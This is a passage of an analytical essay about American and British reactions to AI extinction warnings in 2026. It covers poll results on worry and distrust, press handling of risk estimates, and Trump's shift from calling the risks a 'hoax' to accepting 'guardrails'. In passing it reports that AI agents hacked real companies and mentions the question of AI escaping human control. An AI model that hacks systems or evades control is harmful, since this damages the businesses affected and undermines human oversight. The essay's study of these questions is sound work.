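Britain may be the clearest institutional example of warnings about extinction distracting from present harms. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would no longer focus on bias. But the same announcement gave the institute a team to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child abuse images, which are also present harms, and there is no proof in the announcement that warnings about extinction caused the change.

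To test the argument properly, researchers would need to track the hearings, grants and staff of many such bodies over several years, and compare those that took up existential risk with similar ones that didn't. Kayser-Bril's account of how the European Union weakened its AI Act covers only one case, with no comparison.

### Fear of AI and trust in the people who warn of it

Polls in September 2026 found that most Americans were worried about AI and that most distrusted the people building it. But only about a quarter thought that AI leaders' warnings of extinction were marketing.

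That last figure comes from a Politico poll described in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The poll began the day after Amodei called for slower progress. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken a few days later. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The fourth poll is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier CBS News poll (2026) asked about the companies' motives.

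| Poll | Date and sample | Worry about AI | Trust in companies and their leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 13–15 May, 2,064 adults | 65% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 78% say AI companies encourage AI's use to "give themselves more power" |
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About half say leaders who warn of this believe it; 26% call it marketing |
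| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | 55% say slowing AI down would be good, 13% bad | 73% worry that companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly | No figure on companies; 39% trust neither political party on AI |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, adults nationwide | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies |

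Support for a pause in AI development depends partly on the options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose a slowdown and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

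Majority support for slowing AI down also doesn't show that most people share the companies' reasons. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast without having thought about recursive self-improvement.

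Agreement was strongest on rules, with 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Mentioning the slowdown made it harder to say yes without thinking, although Quinnipiac didn't specify how large it would be.

#### Believing the warning and distrusting the warner

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders. These add up to 147%, so at least 47% must both fear the danger that the companies warn about and distrust the companies' leaders.

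People can both fear AI and distrust the companies that warn about it. Someone who thinks a chemical plant might explode has good reason to distrust its owner, especially if the warning came from the owner. So polls showing fear of AI don't show that the public trusts the companies, and polls showing distrust don't show that the public thinks the danger is invented.

Politico's poll is the most useful on the hype charge because it asked why AI leaders give these warnings. About twice as many people chose sincere belief as chose marketing, and roughly a quarter chose neither. But the question didn't account for executives who believe a warning and also welcome the publicity. In May, CBS News let people choose several motives, and large majorities said the companies wanted to gain power, to advance science and medicine (71%) and to make tasks easier (68%). CBS News asked why companies promote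 AI's use, however, so its 78% figure doesn't measure what people think of the warnings.

Poll answers show how the warnings came across. They also can't establish whether the leaders are sincere, because most respondents know Altman and Amodei only through the news.

#### Did the warnings cause the worry?

The September polls can't show how much of the worry came from the companies' warnings, because the hacking by OpenAI's agents, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had all made the news shortly before. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and many of them must have read about the hacking too. Comparing these people with the other 31% wouldn't help much, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to follow news about it.

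Earlier polls suggest that much of the worry came first:

- Quinnipiac found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September it was 53%.
- An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). That is more than AP-NORC's 64% in September, though the questions may have differed.
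- The share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which is small enough to be chance.

Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI worsened during 2026, after improving for two years. The change was largest among young adults, who had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs, among other things.

These comparisons make it unlikely that the September warnings transformed opinion of AI in general. They are weaker evidence about fear of extinction, which could have risen while views of AI in daily life stayed the same. Opinion just before September is also an imperfect baseline, because the companies had been warning the public since 2023. An experiment could separate the effect of the warnings from that of the hacking by randomly assigning people to see a company's warning, a report of the hacking,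 both, or neither.

#### A fear that few people vote on

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended the day before Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

According to Jain, 25% of voters thought AI would probably kill everyone but didn't rank it among their top two priorities. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did rank AI that high, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected it. Among everyone else, about one in 18 ranked it that high. So voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

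Saying these voters don't care is too strong, since someone worried about rent and medical bills has already used up both choices, and some may think no politician can do anything about AI. But many of the 27% probably didn't feel that what they believed was urgent. The same may be true of Quinnipiac's 73%, about half of whom were only "somewhat" concerned.

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a commercial study of which arguments persuade people, found that respondents supported six proposed AI safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. The study's first messages told people to worry because others had issued warnings, and Engagious concluded that these messages didn't make a plausible case. If that holds more widely, campaigners for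 safety rules gain little by repeating prominent people's warnings.

### How well did the press handle the warnings?

The most common complaint about the coverage is that reporters repeat someone's estimate of the chance of extinction without asking where the number came from. Jones made this complaint about the interviews that followed Coxon's resignation. Lange's story on the Reuters/Ipsos poll also gives Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% without explaining how he arrived at it. A short article about a poll has no room to examine the figure, but Lange could have said that it was a personal estimate. Without that, readers may assume it was the result of a calculation.

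Nobody seems to have counted how many articles about the 2026 warnings gave a probability, or how many of those explained its basis. A good study would count both in a random sample of the articles. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines about AI, by Roe and Perkins (2023), as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up the theme of existential risk. But that study came out three years before the warnings, and headlines can't show what reporters asked.

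Some of the press was skeptical even in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, also quotes a Washington Post article that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" that originated in thought experiments. That was a fair description of most of the evidence at the time. But every disaster that hasn't happened yet is hypothetical, so the word doesn't tell readers how likely it is. A journalist who dismisses the risk because it sounds like science fiction and one who repeats the 10% figure are both taking a position on the probability without looking at the reasons for it.

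The headline of Landymore's (2026) article on Politico's poll, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, did not match what Politico had asked, which was how large the risk was, not how frightened people were. There is also a majority only if the 26% who called the risk "moderate" are counted. Landymore described people who doubt the industry's sincerity as "a loud minority" and wrote that the public was by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying". Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found that only 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in those leaders.

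The best reporting examined checkable claims, as Scientific American did with Anthropic's evidence in June, and eWeek and Fortune did with OpenAI's figures in September. None of these articles settled whether AI might escape human control, but they showed readers which parts of the argument had evidence. Reporters could treat an extinction estimate the same way by asking what it is based on, what would change it, and how accurate the forecaster's earlier predictions were.

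### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

The American government had begun to shift its AI policy before the main warnings of 2026. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 favoured fewer regulations. An executive order on 2 June 2026 modestly increased oversight of the most advanced models, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* two days later, so that post can't have caused the order, but the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April might have contributed.

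President Trump at first rejected the September warnings. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). But in Politico's poll, which was under way that day, 60% of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters.

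Trump argued that slowing down would give China an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders. This argument doesn't depend on the danger being a hoax, since someone could think AI very dangerous and still want the United States to develop it first, as Amodei did in January. But in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite.

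Three weeks later, on 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The announcement is hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, which suggests that he saw advanced AI as a matter of national security. Only Congress can pass the kind of law that Amodei wanted, however, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

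In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

The two November remarks are compatible if the guardrails are weak or voluntary. Neither fits well with the claim that the danger is a hoax, so Trump's language had changed considerably in two months. His policy had changed much less, and he hadn't backed any of the companies' main requests, which were mandatory testing, a power to block releases and a limit on the pace of development. If the companies were hoping for favourable federal rules, their warnings hadn't yet produced any.

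It is as hard to say what changed Trump's tone as what worried the public. The warnings may have persuaded him, but he also had to respond to AI agents hacking real companies, and to an election on 3 November. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. But Jain found in June that AI was a top issue for only a few voters. If that was still true, a politician could ignore it without losing many votes. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, so the opposition had no clear advantage.

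#### Britain tested the models

The British government took the warnings seriously early on and treated them partly as claims to investigate. In November 2023 it held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and it set up its AI testing institute at about the same time. The institute's quick test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is an example of such an investigation.

In 2024 a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, which it listed as cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. It also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe and that there were no early-warning indicators for one. Both opinions are good reasons to test models, because someone who thinks the companies exaggerate should want independent results as much as someone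 who thinks they are right.
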